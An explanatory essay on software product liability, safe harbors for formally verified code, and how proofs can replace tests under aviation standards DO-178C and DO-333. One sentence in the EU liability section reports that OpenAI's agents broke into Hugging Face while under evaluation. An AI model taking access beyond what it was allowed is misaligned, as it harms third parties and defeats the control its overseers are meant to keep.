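The *Restatement* defines a product as tangible personal property, and extends the term to other things that are distributed and used in a similar enough way. Courts have had trouble applying this to software. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom hunters relied on an encyclopedia, ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but said in passing that software that fails to do its job might be one.

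The recent disputes are mostly about apps. In litigation over social media and children, a California state judge ruled in 2023 that the platforms were not products but let the negligence claims go ahead. A few weeks later, a federal judge with similar cases ruled that whether a platform counts as a product depends on the feature at issue, and examined the features one at a time. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury in the state litigation found Meta and YouTube negligent, so the plaintiff won even though the court had not treated the platforms as products.

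In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a teenager who killed himself sued the maker of a chatbot. A federal judge in Florida held in May 2025 that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. Under that distinction, a crash caused by a bad parser is clearly a defect. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. The proposed AI LEAD Act, which Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, would make AI systems products under federal law, but ordinary software that an AI model wrote may not count as an AI system.

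None of this matters much for software inside a physical product such as a car or a pump, because the code is part of the product. The best-known example is *Bookout v. Toyota* (2013). In 2007 a Toyota Camry sped out of control on a road off an Oklahoma highway, injuring the driver, Jean Bookout, and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Toyota blamed the driver, and NASA engineers had earlier searched for an electronic cause of such incidents without finding one.

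Michael Barr, a software engineer and one of the plaintiffs' experts, spent many months examining Toyota's source code. He testified that a single task in the software controlled both the throttle and several of its safety checks, so if that task stopped, the throttle could stay open with nothing to correct it. He also found that the program could use 94% of the memory set aside for its stack (the working space for functions in progress), while Toyota had reported 41%. A stack overflow could corrupt the data that kept the task running. Nobody could show exactly what had happened in Bookout's car, but the jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million. The two sides settled before the jury could consider punitive damages, so the case set no precedent.

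A proof could have settled whether the stack could ever overflow, so the court would not have had to choose between estimates of 94% and 41% stack use. But Barr's account also allowed for a hardware fault that flips one bit in memory, and an ordinary software proof assumes that this never happens. Even with a flawless proof, Toyota could still have faced the criticism that one flipped bit could disable the throttle and its safety checks together.

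### The infusion pump in both systems

Suppose a hospital's pharmacy computer sends orders to a drug pump. Each message begins with the number of doses it contains. Because of a fault, the computer sends a message that gives the count as 24 but contains only 23 doses. The pump's parser, the code that turns the message into a list, reads past the end and crashes. The pump stops delivering the drug that was keeping a patient's blood pressure up, and the injury costs the patient €200,000 in treatment and lost income. The hospital loses €30,000 by taking its other pumps of this model out of service. The parser came from a free open-source library, and nobody had proved anything about it.

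If the hospital is in Germany and the pump went on sale in January 2027, the patient sues the manufacturer. The volunteers who wrote the parser are exempt. The pump's log shows that it stopped during normal use, which is probably an obvious malfunction, so the court presumes a defect. It also presumes causation, because blood pressure typically collapses when a pump stops giving this drug. The manufacturer may blame the pharmacy computer, but another party's error does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the patient. The state-of-knowledge defense should fail, because this kind of bug was familiar long before 2027. The patient recovers the €200,000 and whatever German law allows for pain and suffering, without having to raise the missing proof. The hospital gets nothing under the directive and has to rely on its contract.

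Other patients using the same pump model would benefit too. In *Boston Scientific*, a 2015 pacemaker case, the Court of Justice held that if some units in a series have a potential defect, a court can treat every unit as defective. The new directive adopts this idea, which suits software well because every pump running this version has the same parser.

In the United States, federal law may block the patient's claim, depending on how the Food and Drug Administration reviewed the pump. If the pump was approved through the agency's most demanding review, *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) blocks most claims under state law. Most infusion pumps reach the market by a lighter route, in which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, and federal law usually doesn't block claims over those pumps.

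The patient could then argue that a pump does not ordinarily stop mid-infusion unless something is wrong with it, and the *Restatement* lets a jury infer a defect from that without identifying the specific defect. For a claim of defective design, the patient's expert would propose a parser that compares the announced number of doses with the length of the message, and would have an AI agent prove that the new version never crashes. The maker's best answer is that rejecting the message would also leave the patient without the drug. The expert therefore needs a design that sounds an alarm and continues with the last valid order, and a proof that it does this, not only that it never crashes. The *Restatement* also has a much tougher design test for prescription devices, but few courts have adopted it. The hospital again depends on its contract to recover its lost income.

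The missing proof therefore matters more in the American case. The German patient can win by showing that the pump stopped, but an American patient who has to prove a defective design must point to a better one, and a proof is good evidence that the better design works.

### The AI liability law that the EU dropped

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive as a companion to the Product Liability Directive. It dealt with claims based on fault, which can cover harm that product liability excludes. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI system did. It would not have required anyone to prove software correct. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

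The parties that support Commission president Ursula von der Leyen split on 22 October 2026 over reviving the withdrawn AI liability rules. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Socialist vice-president Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes, whose manufacturer has to pay, and asked for a law that also covers AI testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, answered that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, had taken the same position at a summit in Dublin the week before.

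Van Sparrentak's comparison fits finished software less well, because someone injured by a program on sale in the EU will have much the same claim as someone injured by a charger, whether a person or an AI model wrote the code. Her point about testing is stronger. OpenAI's agents were being evaluated when they broke into Hugging Face in July, and Hugging Face, as a company, cannot claim under the Product Liability Directive.

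## Should a proof protect a software maker from being sued?

No law yet gives a software maker immunity for having a machine-checked proof. *A formal methods safe harbor* (Wood 2019), an MIT master's thesis, proposed a limited immunity of this kind when few makers could have afforded the proofs. Most other American proposals, and the existing state laws, base protection largely on the practices a firm follows, but cheap proofs would let lawmakers base it on what the firm's software does.

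### Wood's shield against the Federal Trade Commission

Wood was concerned with the Internet of Things, meaning devices such as light switches and cameras that run software and connect to a network. Attackers can exploit bugs in them, and buyers cannot inspect the code. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, can act against makers with poor data security, which it treats as an "unfair" practice. By statute, a practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and its benefits do not outweigh that injury.

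A firm cannot easily tell in advance whether it passes that test. According to the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Regulators in Cyberia*, a critical account, the FTC has brought more than 200 cyber and privacy cases but has issued very little guidance on what "unfair" means. Some settlements let the agency monitor a company for 20 years. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order required a reasonable security program without naming any specific practice LabMD had to stop.

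Under Wood's proposal, a manufacturer that used formal verification to make its devices more secure would be immune from unfairness cases. The manufacturer and the FTC would agree on what it was defending against by using the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of types of software flaw. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, maintains the catalogue. Entry 125 is reading outside a list, as the faulty list function does, and a maker could prove that its code never does this. Ruling out entry 306, a missing login check, takes a different theorem, for example that a camera sends no pictures until somebody has logged in.

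Wood's technical example was a connected lightbulb switch with a proof that certain kinds of software exploit cannot work against it. A switch has one simple job, so the example is weak evidence that a maker could do the same for a camera or a pump. Wood also wanted the requirements to rise over time so makers would have a reason to prove more.

Much would depend on which weaknesses the FTC required a proof to rule out. Its first case over a connected device, in 2013, concerned TRENDnet's home cameras. A software fault let anyone with a camera's internet address watch without a password, and hackers posted links to live video from nearly 700 cameras. A proof that the cameras' software never crashed or misused memory could have been valid despite this fault.

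Wood's shield would not affect private lawsuits. Consumers cannot sue under the FTC Act themselves, so they would keep every claim they now have, but they would lose the agency's help.

### Minimum standards and protection above them

In *Standards for Software Liability*, Dempsey, a policy adviser at Stanford, starts from private lawsuits, mainly by the businesses that bear the losses from insecure software. Dempsey wants Congress to pass a law with three parts.

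A minimum standard, or floor, would cover well-known flaws that no product should have, such as default passwords and buffer overflows. A maker would be liable almost automatically if an attacker exploited one of these and caused harm. For other flaws, courts would ask whether a reasonable alternative design existed, as they do for cars and toasters. A maker that followed sound development practices, such as fuzzing, automated code analysis and recording where each component came from, would be protected from claims over hard-to-detect flaws not covered by the floor.

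In the interview *Jim Dempsey on Standards for Software Liability* (Pell and Dempsey, 2024), Dempsey explains why he would not also base the floor on practices. The best-known federal guidance, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lets developers identify their own risks and choose measures to match, so a developer that underestimates its risks can comply while doing very little. He would have the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, base the floor on weaknesses it selects from the 934 then in MITRE's catalogue.

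Resilient Cyber's *Software* quotes an objection from Jeff Williams, a veteran of application security. Every type of flaw has some obvious instances and some extremely complex ones, and Williams finds it hard to blame a developer for the complex ones. Cheap proofs weaken this objection because a proof that a program never reads outside its memory covers obscure cases as well as obvious ones. A developer who can get such a proof for $30,000 has less excuse for a complex memory error.

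Cheap proofs would also change the third part of Dempsey's proposal. It relies on good practices because no practice can guarantee that software is free of hard-to-detect flaws. A proof can guarantee that for some classes of flaw, but not all. According to Lawfare, nine of the weaknesses on one of MITRE's lists of the 25 most dangerous are design flaws, which often come from leaving out a security control. A maker can't prove that a control works unless someone has thought to specify it.

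Bambauer and Teplinsky (2023), in *Shields Up For Software*, propose a similar pair of rules, a sword and a shield. The sword would impose automatic liability for the worst practices, such as a built-in administrator password that nobody can change. The shield would give automatic immunity for following listed best practices, but only for the parts of the software that comply. Old code would qualify for the shield at once but would be exempt from the sword for three years. CISA would update both lists every year.

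Their later primer, *Standards of Care and Safe Harbors in Software Liability* (Bambauer and Teplinsky, 2024), distinguishes standards of care from safe harbors, which people often confuse. A standard of care is the level of conduct a firm must meet to avoid being negligent, and sometimes a court decides what that level was only after an accident. A safe harbor states in advance what a firm must do to be protected from liability. That protection can be absolute, it can be a presumption that the injured person may disprove, or it can increase with the strength of the evidence that the software is secure.

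### What became of the 2023 plan

In its National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023, the Biden administration promised to work with Congress on a law making software companies liable. The law would stop companies with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract, and would set higher standards of care for high-risk uses. Companies that developed and maintained their software securely would get a safe harbor, based partly on NIST's guidance. Techdirt's *Move Over, Software Developers* (2023), a critical article, quotes the main passage.

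Congress never passed such a law. The Record's *The struggle for software liability* reports that White House officials held a symposium with legal experts in April 2024 and planned to keep consulting until March 2025, by which time Biden had left office. Software companies argued that liability would divert money and attention from security to compliance. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor, replied that car regulation had not led to car makers being sued out of existence. Dempsey's *The MAGA Case for Software Liability* (February 2025) said that one could normally assume the idea was dead, but urged the new administration to take up parts of it.

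The White House released *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026) in March 2026. It promises to reduce compliance burdens and "address liability", which could mean more liability or less. Mayer Brown's *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy for America and Related Executive Order* (2026) describes the strategy as a departure from the earlier effort to shift liability to developers.

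Members of Congress have proposed both extending and limiting technology firms' liability. A bill from Senators Hawley and Murphy would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). A separate Senate proposal would limit major technology firms' cyber liability and states' power to act against them, according to *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, a November 2026 article by EPIC, a privacy group that opposes the proposal.

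### What state laws already protect

Several states have cybersecurity safe harbors, but they mainly help firms that hold personal data and suffer a breach. Ohio passed the first in 2018. To qualify under the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, a business must create, maintain and comply with a written security program that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's cybersecurity framework, the ISO 27000 standards or, for regulated firms, the federal health-privacy security rules. When a framework changes, the business has a year to conform to the new version.

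In return, the business gets an affirmative defense, which it must raise and prove itself. The defense applies to tort claims that poor security controls led to a data breach. It doesn't cover contract claims, and it would not help a pump maker whose software gave a patient the wrong dose.

The Ohio State Bar Association points out that the act gives no test for whether a program "reasonably conforms", so a firm may not learn whether it is protected until after a long dispute about its paperwork. The act lets the scale of the program depend on the cost and availability of security tools, so cheaper verification could raise what a court expects of a large company. However, none of the listed frameworks requires an ordinary business to prove its software correct.

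Other states offer different protection. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, sorts the laws into those that provide a defense, those that protect against class actions, and those that limit damages. Oklahoma's law, in force since January 2026, requires "reasonable safeguards" and proper notice of a breach. Texas began protecting small companies in September 2025. Cybersecurity Law & Strategy (2025) counted it as the sixth state to create a safe harbor, though the count depends on how "safe harbor" is defined.

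### Attaching the protection to a result

Unlike any of these laws, a proof gives a court evidence it can check without trusting the firm. Under Ohio's law, somebody has to read the security program, interview staff and decide whether they followed it. With a proof, an expert reruns the checker, which takes minutes if the proof is small, and then reviews the specification, the assumptions and whether the device runs the proved program.

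Bambauer and Teplinsky consider outside testing the most effective way to check compliance but probably the most expensive, and they cite the Pentagon's certification program for contractors as a warning. Proofs would also lower this cost, because an agency could rerun the checker itself and spend its experts' time on specifications.

But granting immunity for just any proof would be a mistake. Suppose a maker's cameras cause $100,000 of expected harm a year: $20,000 from memory errors, $50,000 from a default password, and $30,000 from other faults. A proof that rules out memory errors costs $30,000, and removing the default password costs $5,000. The table shows what a maker would do if it cared only about its own costs.

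| Rule | What the maker does | Harm left each year | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Nothing | $100,000 | Customers |
| Full liability | Buys the proof and removes the password | $30,000 | Maker |
| Full liability, with immunity for any proof | Buys the proof and keeps the password | $80,000 | Customers |
| Full liability, with immunity only for memory errors | Buys the proof and removes the password | $30,000 | Maker |

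If any proof gave a software maker immunity from lawsuits, the maker would have no reason to spend $5,000 fixing a problem that does $50,000 of damage a year. Limiting the immunity to memory errors restores that reason, but the result is the same as with no immunity, because a valid proof already prevents nearly all the harm that the limited immunity would cover. The limited immunity would mainly save legal costs. For example, if a customer whose camera leaked video alleged a memory error, the maker could get that claim dismissed early instead of paying experts to argue about it.

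The first row better describes many American software sellers today, at least for financial losses. A shield gives them little reason to produce proofs, because their contracts and the economic loss rule already block the claims it would cover. Congress would have to create the liability first, as Dempsey and the 2023 strategy both proposed.

### Designs that answer the objections

If makers write their own specifications, they will be tempted to choose weak ones, and some may submit vacuous proofs. Dempsey saw the same weakness in NIST's guidance, where developers set their own requirements. An agency could instead approve standard specifications for components that many products share, such as code that reads a common file format or checks a login. The electricity industry drafts security standards for the power grid, and a federal regulator approves them or sends them back. Dempsey suggests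 this model for development standards, and it would also work for specifications.

Before approving a specification, the agency could require that old versions of the component with known bugs fail it, much as Google DeepMind tested its Signal theorems. A pump's dosing rules are particular to that pump, so they would have no standard specification, and the maker could still be sued over them under ordinary law.

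A standard specification can be wrong, and then every product built to it has the same flaw. If the law had protected Wi-Fi device makers because of the 2005 proof that the key exchange was secure, thousands of them might have claimed immunity for the KRACK attack. Protection should therefore end some months after researchers publish a flaw in the specification, unless the maker proves its code against the corrected version. Bambauer and Teplinsky also warn that large firms may lobby for requirements that are expensive but not very effective, to keep smaller rivals out. Cheap proofs reduce that danger but don't remove it, because a firm could still lobby for a specification that only its own product meets.

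The most serious objection is that injured people would go uncompensated. When federal regulators planned a security label for connected devices, EPIC opposed any safe harbor in civil lawsuits for products that carried it, arguing that a safe harbor would reduce consumers' trust and makers' compliance. A presumption in the maker's favor that the injured person can disprove would address much of this concern.

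Suppose the maker of an infusion pump has proved that the pump's network code cannot crash, and the pump stops during an infusion. The court would presume that the network code was not at fault. The patient could overcome the presumption by showing that the pump's log records a crash in that code, that the installed version was not the proved one, or that the proof assumed a different chip. If the pump instead kept running and gave the wrong dose, the presumption would not apply.

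A federal law, the SAFETY Act of 2002, already contains a much stronger presumption. It protects sellers of approved anti-terrorism products from lawsuits over terrorist attacks. Pillsbury's *White House Introduces Cyber Trust Mark Program* describes protections ranging from a cap on damages to a presumption that courts will dismiss the claims. A victim can overcome that presumption only by showing fraud or willful misconduct in the seller's application to the government. A similar rule for software would protect a maker that had honestly used the wrong model of its chip, leaving the patient to bear the loss. The maker should bear it instead, because it chose the assumptions and can insure against errors in them. The SAFETY Act also makes sellers carry liability insurance, a requirement worth copying.

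A fixed standard could also keep firms from improving their practices, because they may do only what earns them immunity. A narrow shield limits this effect, since the maker stays liable for everything it has not proved. Updating the standard yearly, with a grace period like Ohio's, would help too. The most basic requirements would not go out of date quickly. Dempsey notes that 15 weaknesses appeared on all of MITRE's yearly lists from 2019 to 2023.

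EU countries have less room for such experiments. The EU's new product liability directive lists the defenses a maker can use, and member states generally may not add others, so a national safe harbor could not block a patient's claim. A proof could only support an existing defense, such as the one for defects that nobody could have discovered.

In the United States, Wood's shield would be the easiest to try, because the FTC could adopt it without Congress by announcing that it will not bring unfairness cases over a weakness that a maker has proved absent. It made a similar promise in 2017 to companies that collect children's voice recordings only to carry out spoken commands. Later commissioners could withdraw such a promise, so a maker might not want to spend much on a proof just to get this protection.

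## What could proofs replace in aircraft software certification under DO-178C?

Aviation already has written rules for using a proof in place of a test. Makers of airliner software follow DO-178C, a standard that the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed in 2011. Its supplement, DO-333, sets the conditions for formal verification. Airbus was replacing some tests with proofs before the supplement existed.

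American and European law requires that failures which could destroy an aircraft be extremely improbable. Regulators accept DO-178C as one way to show this for software, but no statute requires it. *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), closely matches the guidance of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A manufacturer may use another method if it can persuade the regulator to accept it, and a joint EASA and FAA task force has drawn up criteria for judging alternatives.

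### Five levels of evidence

Before anyone writes the software, engineers assess how its failure would affect the aircraft. This assessment sets the software's level, which determines how many objectives the developer must meet. An objective is something the developer has to show, for example that the source code complies with the detailed requirements.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check | Code that tests must exercise |
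|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: normally the loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major: much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 26 | 2 | No requirement |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

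Under DO-178C, a check is independent if someone other than the author does it, or if a tool does the equivalent work. A proof checker could therefore, in principle, provide the independence.

The developer turns the requirements for the whole system into high-level requirements for the software, then into low-level requirements that a programmer can code from directly. Suppose a high-level requirement is that the engines may produce reverse thrust only on the ground. The low-level requirement might be to allow it when there is weight on the wheels and at least one of the two main wheels is spinning. The developer has to trace each requirement down to the code and tests that satisfy it, and trace each piece of code back up to a requirement. Code that traces to no requirement is either a mistake or a sign that someone forgot to write the requirement down.

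Tests come from the requirements and must include abnormal as well as normal inputs. A tester who followed this rule for the faulty list function would probably have tried n = 0. Verification accounts for more than half the cost of developing avionics software.

### What Level A coverage shows

After running the tests, the developer measures how much of the code they exercised. At Level A the measure is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the result while the other conditions stay the same.

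The reverse-thrust decision has three conditions and so eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC.

| Test | Weight on wheels | Left wheel spinning | Right wheel spinning | Reverse thrust allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the weight on the wheels, tests 1 and 3 only in the left wheel, and tests 3 and 4 only in the right wheel. The result changes in each pair. A decision with 20 conditions has more than a million combinations, but MC/DC can need as few as 21 tests.

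The smaller set of tests can miss errors. Suppose the programmer misread the requirement and wrote code that allows reverse thrust when *exactly* one wheel is spinning. All four tests would still pass and coverage would still be complete, but reverse thrust would be unavailable on a normal landing, when both wheels spin. A sensible tester would also test a normal landing, but the coverage rule does not require it. A proof has to cover all eight combinations, so an attempt to prove this code correct would fail.

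Neither method can show whether the requirement itself is good. In 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw on a wet runway in a crosswind, and for about nine seconds its systems did not detect that it was fully on the ground. The braking systems started late, the aircraft ran off the runway, and two people died.

### What DO-333 lets a proof replace

DO-333 defines formal methods broadly, covering machine-checked proofs, model checking and abstract interpretation, which runs a program on whole ranges of values at once to show, for example, that no calculation can overflow. Brown, Delseny and colleagues described the supplement in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* (2010), while they were helping to draft it.

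Proofs can replace many human reviews of requirements, design and source code. If a developer has written both the high-level and low-level requirements in a formal language, a proof can show that the low-level requirements satisfy the high-level ones. A tool can check that no two requirements conflict. Brown and colleagues point out that proof suits requirements containing "always" or "never", because no finite set of tests can show that reverse thrust never comes on in the air.

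A proof can also replace the tests that check code against its low-level requirements, which developers usually run one function at a time. Analysis can replace measurement in finding a program's longest possible running time and maximum stack use.

In return, the developer must justify the method. The notation needs an exact mathematical meaning, and the method must be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it might be false. Many popular bug-finding tools are not sound because they are designed to find some bugs without proving that none remain. The developer must also describe and justify every assumption. If a proof assumes that the airspeed reading is between 0 and 1,000 knots, something must guarantee that range, such as a check in the sensor software.

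Someone must also review whether each formal requirement faithfully represents the English one. Where the two differ, the formal version must be the stricter one. Brown and colleagues note that this may be hard to show when the difference is large. Because AI models often write faulty specifications, this review may become one of the most important steps.

### What stands in for structural coverage

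MC/DC measures tests, so it makes no sense for a proof. But coverage also helps find problems in the requirements and the code. If no test reaches a line, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the line may be dead code that can never run. A proof covers every input, so it doesn't need the missing test, but it could succeed without revealing a missing requirement or dead code. The drafters therefore replaced coverage with four checks.

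First, the proof must cover each requirement completely, and the developer must verify the assumptions behind it. Second, the set of requirements must be complete, with an output defined for every input. Suppose the requirement gave only the input combinations in which reverse thrust is allowed. Code that always allowed it, even at cruising altitude, could then be proved to meet the requirement. Brown and colleagues write that structural coverage analysis becomes compulsory again if the developer cannot demonstrate completeness.

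Third, the developer must look for unintended data flows. If the reverse-thrust code also reads the cabin temperature, either a requirement is missing or the code is wrong. The last check is for dead code, which DO-333 leaves to review or analysis, as DO-178C does.

AI should help most with the first of these, since it makes the proof itself much easier to produce. It can also help people search for missing cases, but engineers still have to decide what the software should do in those cases.

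An article in Military Embedded Systems on replacing unit tests with proofs in the SPARK programming language reported no general consensus on how to apply DO-333. In 2020 a developer asked why most of the supplement's tables have an extra objective for justifying the formal method, but the one on testing the finished program does not. The Forum for Aeronautical Software answered in *Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020) that the objective does apply to finished programs but is in the next table. A supplier that has never used DO-333 might reasonably prefer tests that its certification office has accepted many times.

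### Which tests remain

Brown and colleagues wrote that testing would stay mandatory and be the main way to verify the finished program. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), slides from the same drafting group, adds that conventional coverage applies wherever a developer still uses tests for the compiled code.

The hardest tests to replace with proofs are those run on the aircraft's own computer. They can reveal badly timed interrupts, two devices competing for the same data bus, or software that responds badly to a brief loss of power. A proof relies on a model of the hardware, and these tests can check whether that model is right. They also catch simple mistakes, such as two swapped sensor wires.

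### What Airbus, Dassault and NASA have learned

Souyris, Wiels and colleagues report in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* that Airbus has been building formal verification into its development process since 2001. One of the main uses, described in *Lessons from 20 Years of Industrial Formal Methods*, was on the A380, where Airbus engineers used a tool called Caveat to prove properties of large parts of the flight control and guidance software. They proved properties of each function instead of writing tests for it. In 2003 another tool, Astrée, took less than two hours to show that the A340's main flight-control program, 132,000 lines of C, had no run-time errors such as overflows or reads outside an array.

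These proofs cost far less than seL4's because they proved less. Each Caveat proof covered one small function, and automatic provers did most of the proving. Astrée's result is close to the no-crash theorems that Anthropic and Theorem proved for open-source libraries, although flight-control code is easier because it avoids many of the features that make ordinary C hard to analyse.

Dassault, which makes business jets and fighters, replaced some robustness tests of its flight-control software with formal analysis. Moy, Ledinot and colleagues report in *Testing or Formal Verification* that replacing tests with proofs was cost-effective for both Dassault and Airbus. The savings came from maintenance, because engineers could redo the verification faster each time the software changed.

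A rough calculation shows why the repetition matters. Suppose a supplier writes a 10,000-line Level A component for $1 million, or $100 a line, and $200,000 of that goes to testing individual functions. (Both figures are assumptions, as suppliers rarely publish their costs.) At seL4's rate of $345 a line, a proof by hand would cost $3.45 million, so the supplier would keep testing. The AI-assisted proof of the xv6 kernel cost about $19 a line, mostly for the experts' time. At that rate, the proof would cost $194,000, roughly the same as the tests, before the cost of justifying the method to a regulator.

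The supplier gains only if the component changes. If redoing a quarter of the tests for each new version costs $50,000 and repairing the proof costs $20,000, the supplier saves $150,000 over five new versions. Five is a modest estimate, since airliners stay in service for decades.

NASA tried to make formal methods easier for newcomers with *DO-333 Case Studies*, which came out of a 2012 contract with Boeing and the avionics supplier Rockwell Collins. The researchers applied theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to one example, a two-channel flight guidance system, and showed which DO-178C objectives each kind of evidence could satisfy. The work was a demonstration, and no regulator certified the result.

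### Who has to qualify the AI?

DO-178C requires tool qualification when a tool replaces or automates a step of the process and nobody checks its output. A companion document, DO-330, describes how to qualify a tool at each of five levels. The most demanding, TQL-1, applies when a tool's output goes into Level A software and could introduce an error. It requires roughly the same evidence for the tool as for the aircraft software. The least demanding, TQL-5, applies to a tool that could miss an error but not introduce one. The developer mainly has to show by testing that the tool does what it is supposed to do.

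An AI model could hardly pass TQL-1, because nobody wrote requirements to which its individual parameters could be traced. *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs* (Seres, 2025), a set of slides from a company that sells AI tools for this kind of work, calls DO-330 qualification of language models not currently feasible.

An AI that writes proofs doesn't need tool qualification, because the proof never goes into the aircraft and a proof checker has to accept it first. The developer therefore qualifies the checker, probably at TQL-5, or at TQL-4 if the developer also uses the proof to justify skipping other Level A or B checks. The tool that translates the program into the checker's language needs qualification too, because a bug in it could mean that the proof is about a slightly different program.

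Engineers worked out this approach before AI wrote proofs. NASA's *DO-330 Case Studies* notes that formal methods tools had rarely been qualified, so NASA paid for simulated attempts between 2014 and 2016. In NASA's project with Rockwell Collins and the University of Iowa, the team prepared a qualification package for Kind 2, a model checker. They also had Kind 2 write a proof of each result for a separate, much simpler checker, so that a developer could qualify the simpler program instead of Kind 2. An AI model can produce the proofs in place of Kind 2.

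EASA (2026) took a similar position in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in Kuala Lumpur in September. A tool may not need qualification if somebody "fully and independently" verifies its outputs. If people rely on an output in safety-related work without that verification, they should qualify the tool to a level that fits the risk. The paper sets out the agency's approach but is not binding. It does not mention proofs, but a proof checker verifies a tool's output about as fully and independently as possible.

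The argument fails when AI writes the requirements, because a proof checker cannot establish that a requirement describes what the aircraft needs. If an AI model writes both the code and the formal requirement, the checker establishes only that the two agree, and both may be based on the same misreading of the English requirement.

| What the AI writes | What can check it | Does the AI need qualification? |
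|---|---|---|
| A proof | A qualified proof checker | No, if the checker covers the whole proof |
| Source code | A proof, or the usual reviews and tests | No, if the developer does all of them |
| A formal version of an English requirement | A person who compares the two | No, if a person reviews every one |
| The English requirement | Engineers who know the aircraft | No, if they review every one |

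The last two rows depend on people reading carefully, which gets harder when the AI is usually right. An engineer who has approved 300 good requirements may not read the next one as closely. This matters already, because *Enabling Digital Transformation in Aerospace* (2026) proposes using specially trained language models to write high-level and low-level requirements for DO-178C projects. If reviewers only sample the results, the developer is relying on the AI's output and would have to qualify the AI.

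Wei and Zhu (2026) argue in *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* that AI-written code accepted with minimal review has no path to certification under DO-178C. They propose a system in which an AI drafts Java code and established modelling tools check it formally. They call this a step toward certification and consider it an advantage that the developer never has to read the formal models. But DO-333 requires someone to show that the formal statement matches the requirement, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that without reading the statement or qualifying the tools that produced it.

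### From source code to the program that flies

Aircraft run compiled code, but developers mostly review and prove source code. At Level A, DO-178C therefore requires extra verification of any compiled code that the developer cannot trace to the source. For example, the compiler might turn one line that copies a large record into a loop, and tests can cover that line without exercising the loop properly.

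DO-333 has a matching rule for proofs. A developer who proves a property of the source code and wants credit for the compiled program must show that compiling preserves the property. Developers traditionally do this by turning off the compiler's optimisations, so that each line of source becomes a predictable pattern of instructions that engineers can inspect. This makes the program slower.

CompCert, the proved C compiler that Airbus has used, is a better option because its theorem is very close to what the rule requires. The developer can therefore turn the optimisations on. Airbus's 12% saving in running time is useful because a slower program may need a faster processor, which the manufacturer would also have to certify. The theorem does not cover assembly and linking, so the developer still has to check those steps.

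The other way is to prove the compiled program directly, as this year's proofs for open-source libraries and Signal did. *Using Formal Proof to meet Executable Object Code and Coverage Objectives* (O'Halloran and Tudor, 2017) described an early proof of concept aimed at unmanned aircraft. Proofs about compiled code were then so laborious that few suppliers would have considered them. Now an AI agent can write one. A developer who changes compilers or turns on optimisations needs a new proof each time, but not a new argument about the compiler. The developer also needs an accurate model of the aircraft's processor, which may be expensive for an old or unusual chip.

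### The Boeing 737 MAX

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) states that no commercial aircraft crash has been attributed to a failure in software certified under DO-178. That record depends on what counts as a software failure, because the software that pushed two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft into the dives that killed 346 people did what its requirements specified.

The MAX's engines were larger and further forward than those of earlier 737s, which tended to raise the nose in some manoeuvres. Boeing added a function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the wing met the air at too steep an angle. MCAS read that angle from only one of the aircraft's two sensors. On 29 October 2018 the sensor on a Lion Air flight read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on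 10 March 2019 after another bad reading.

Boeing's safety assessment rated an unintended MCAS activation as hazardous at worst, one step below catastrophic. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds, and did not properly account for the other alarms that a bad sensor would set off at the same time. After early analysis had used a limit of 0.6 degrees, Boeing also increased how far MCAS could move the tail in one activation to 2.5 degrees.

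Suppose Boeing had proved that the MCAS code met its specification. The specification would have required the software to move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees when the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and the measured angle of attack was above a limit. The code did this, so the proof would have succeeded for every sensor reading, including false ones. DO-333's completeness check would not have caught the problem either, because the requirements defined an output for every input.

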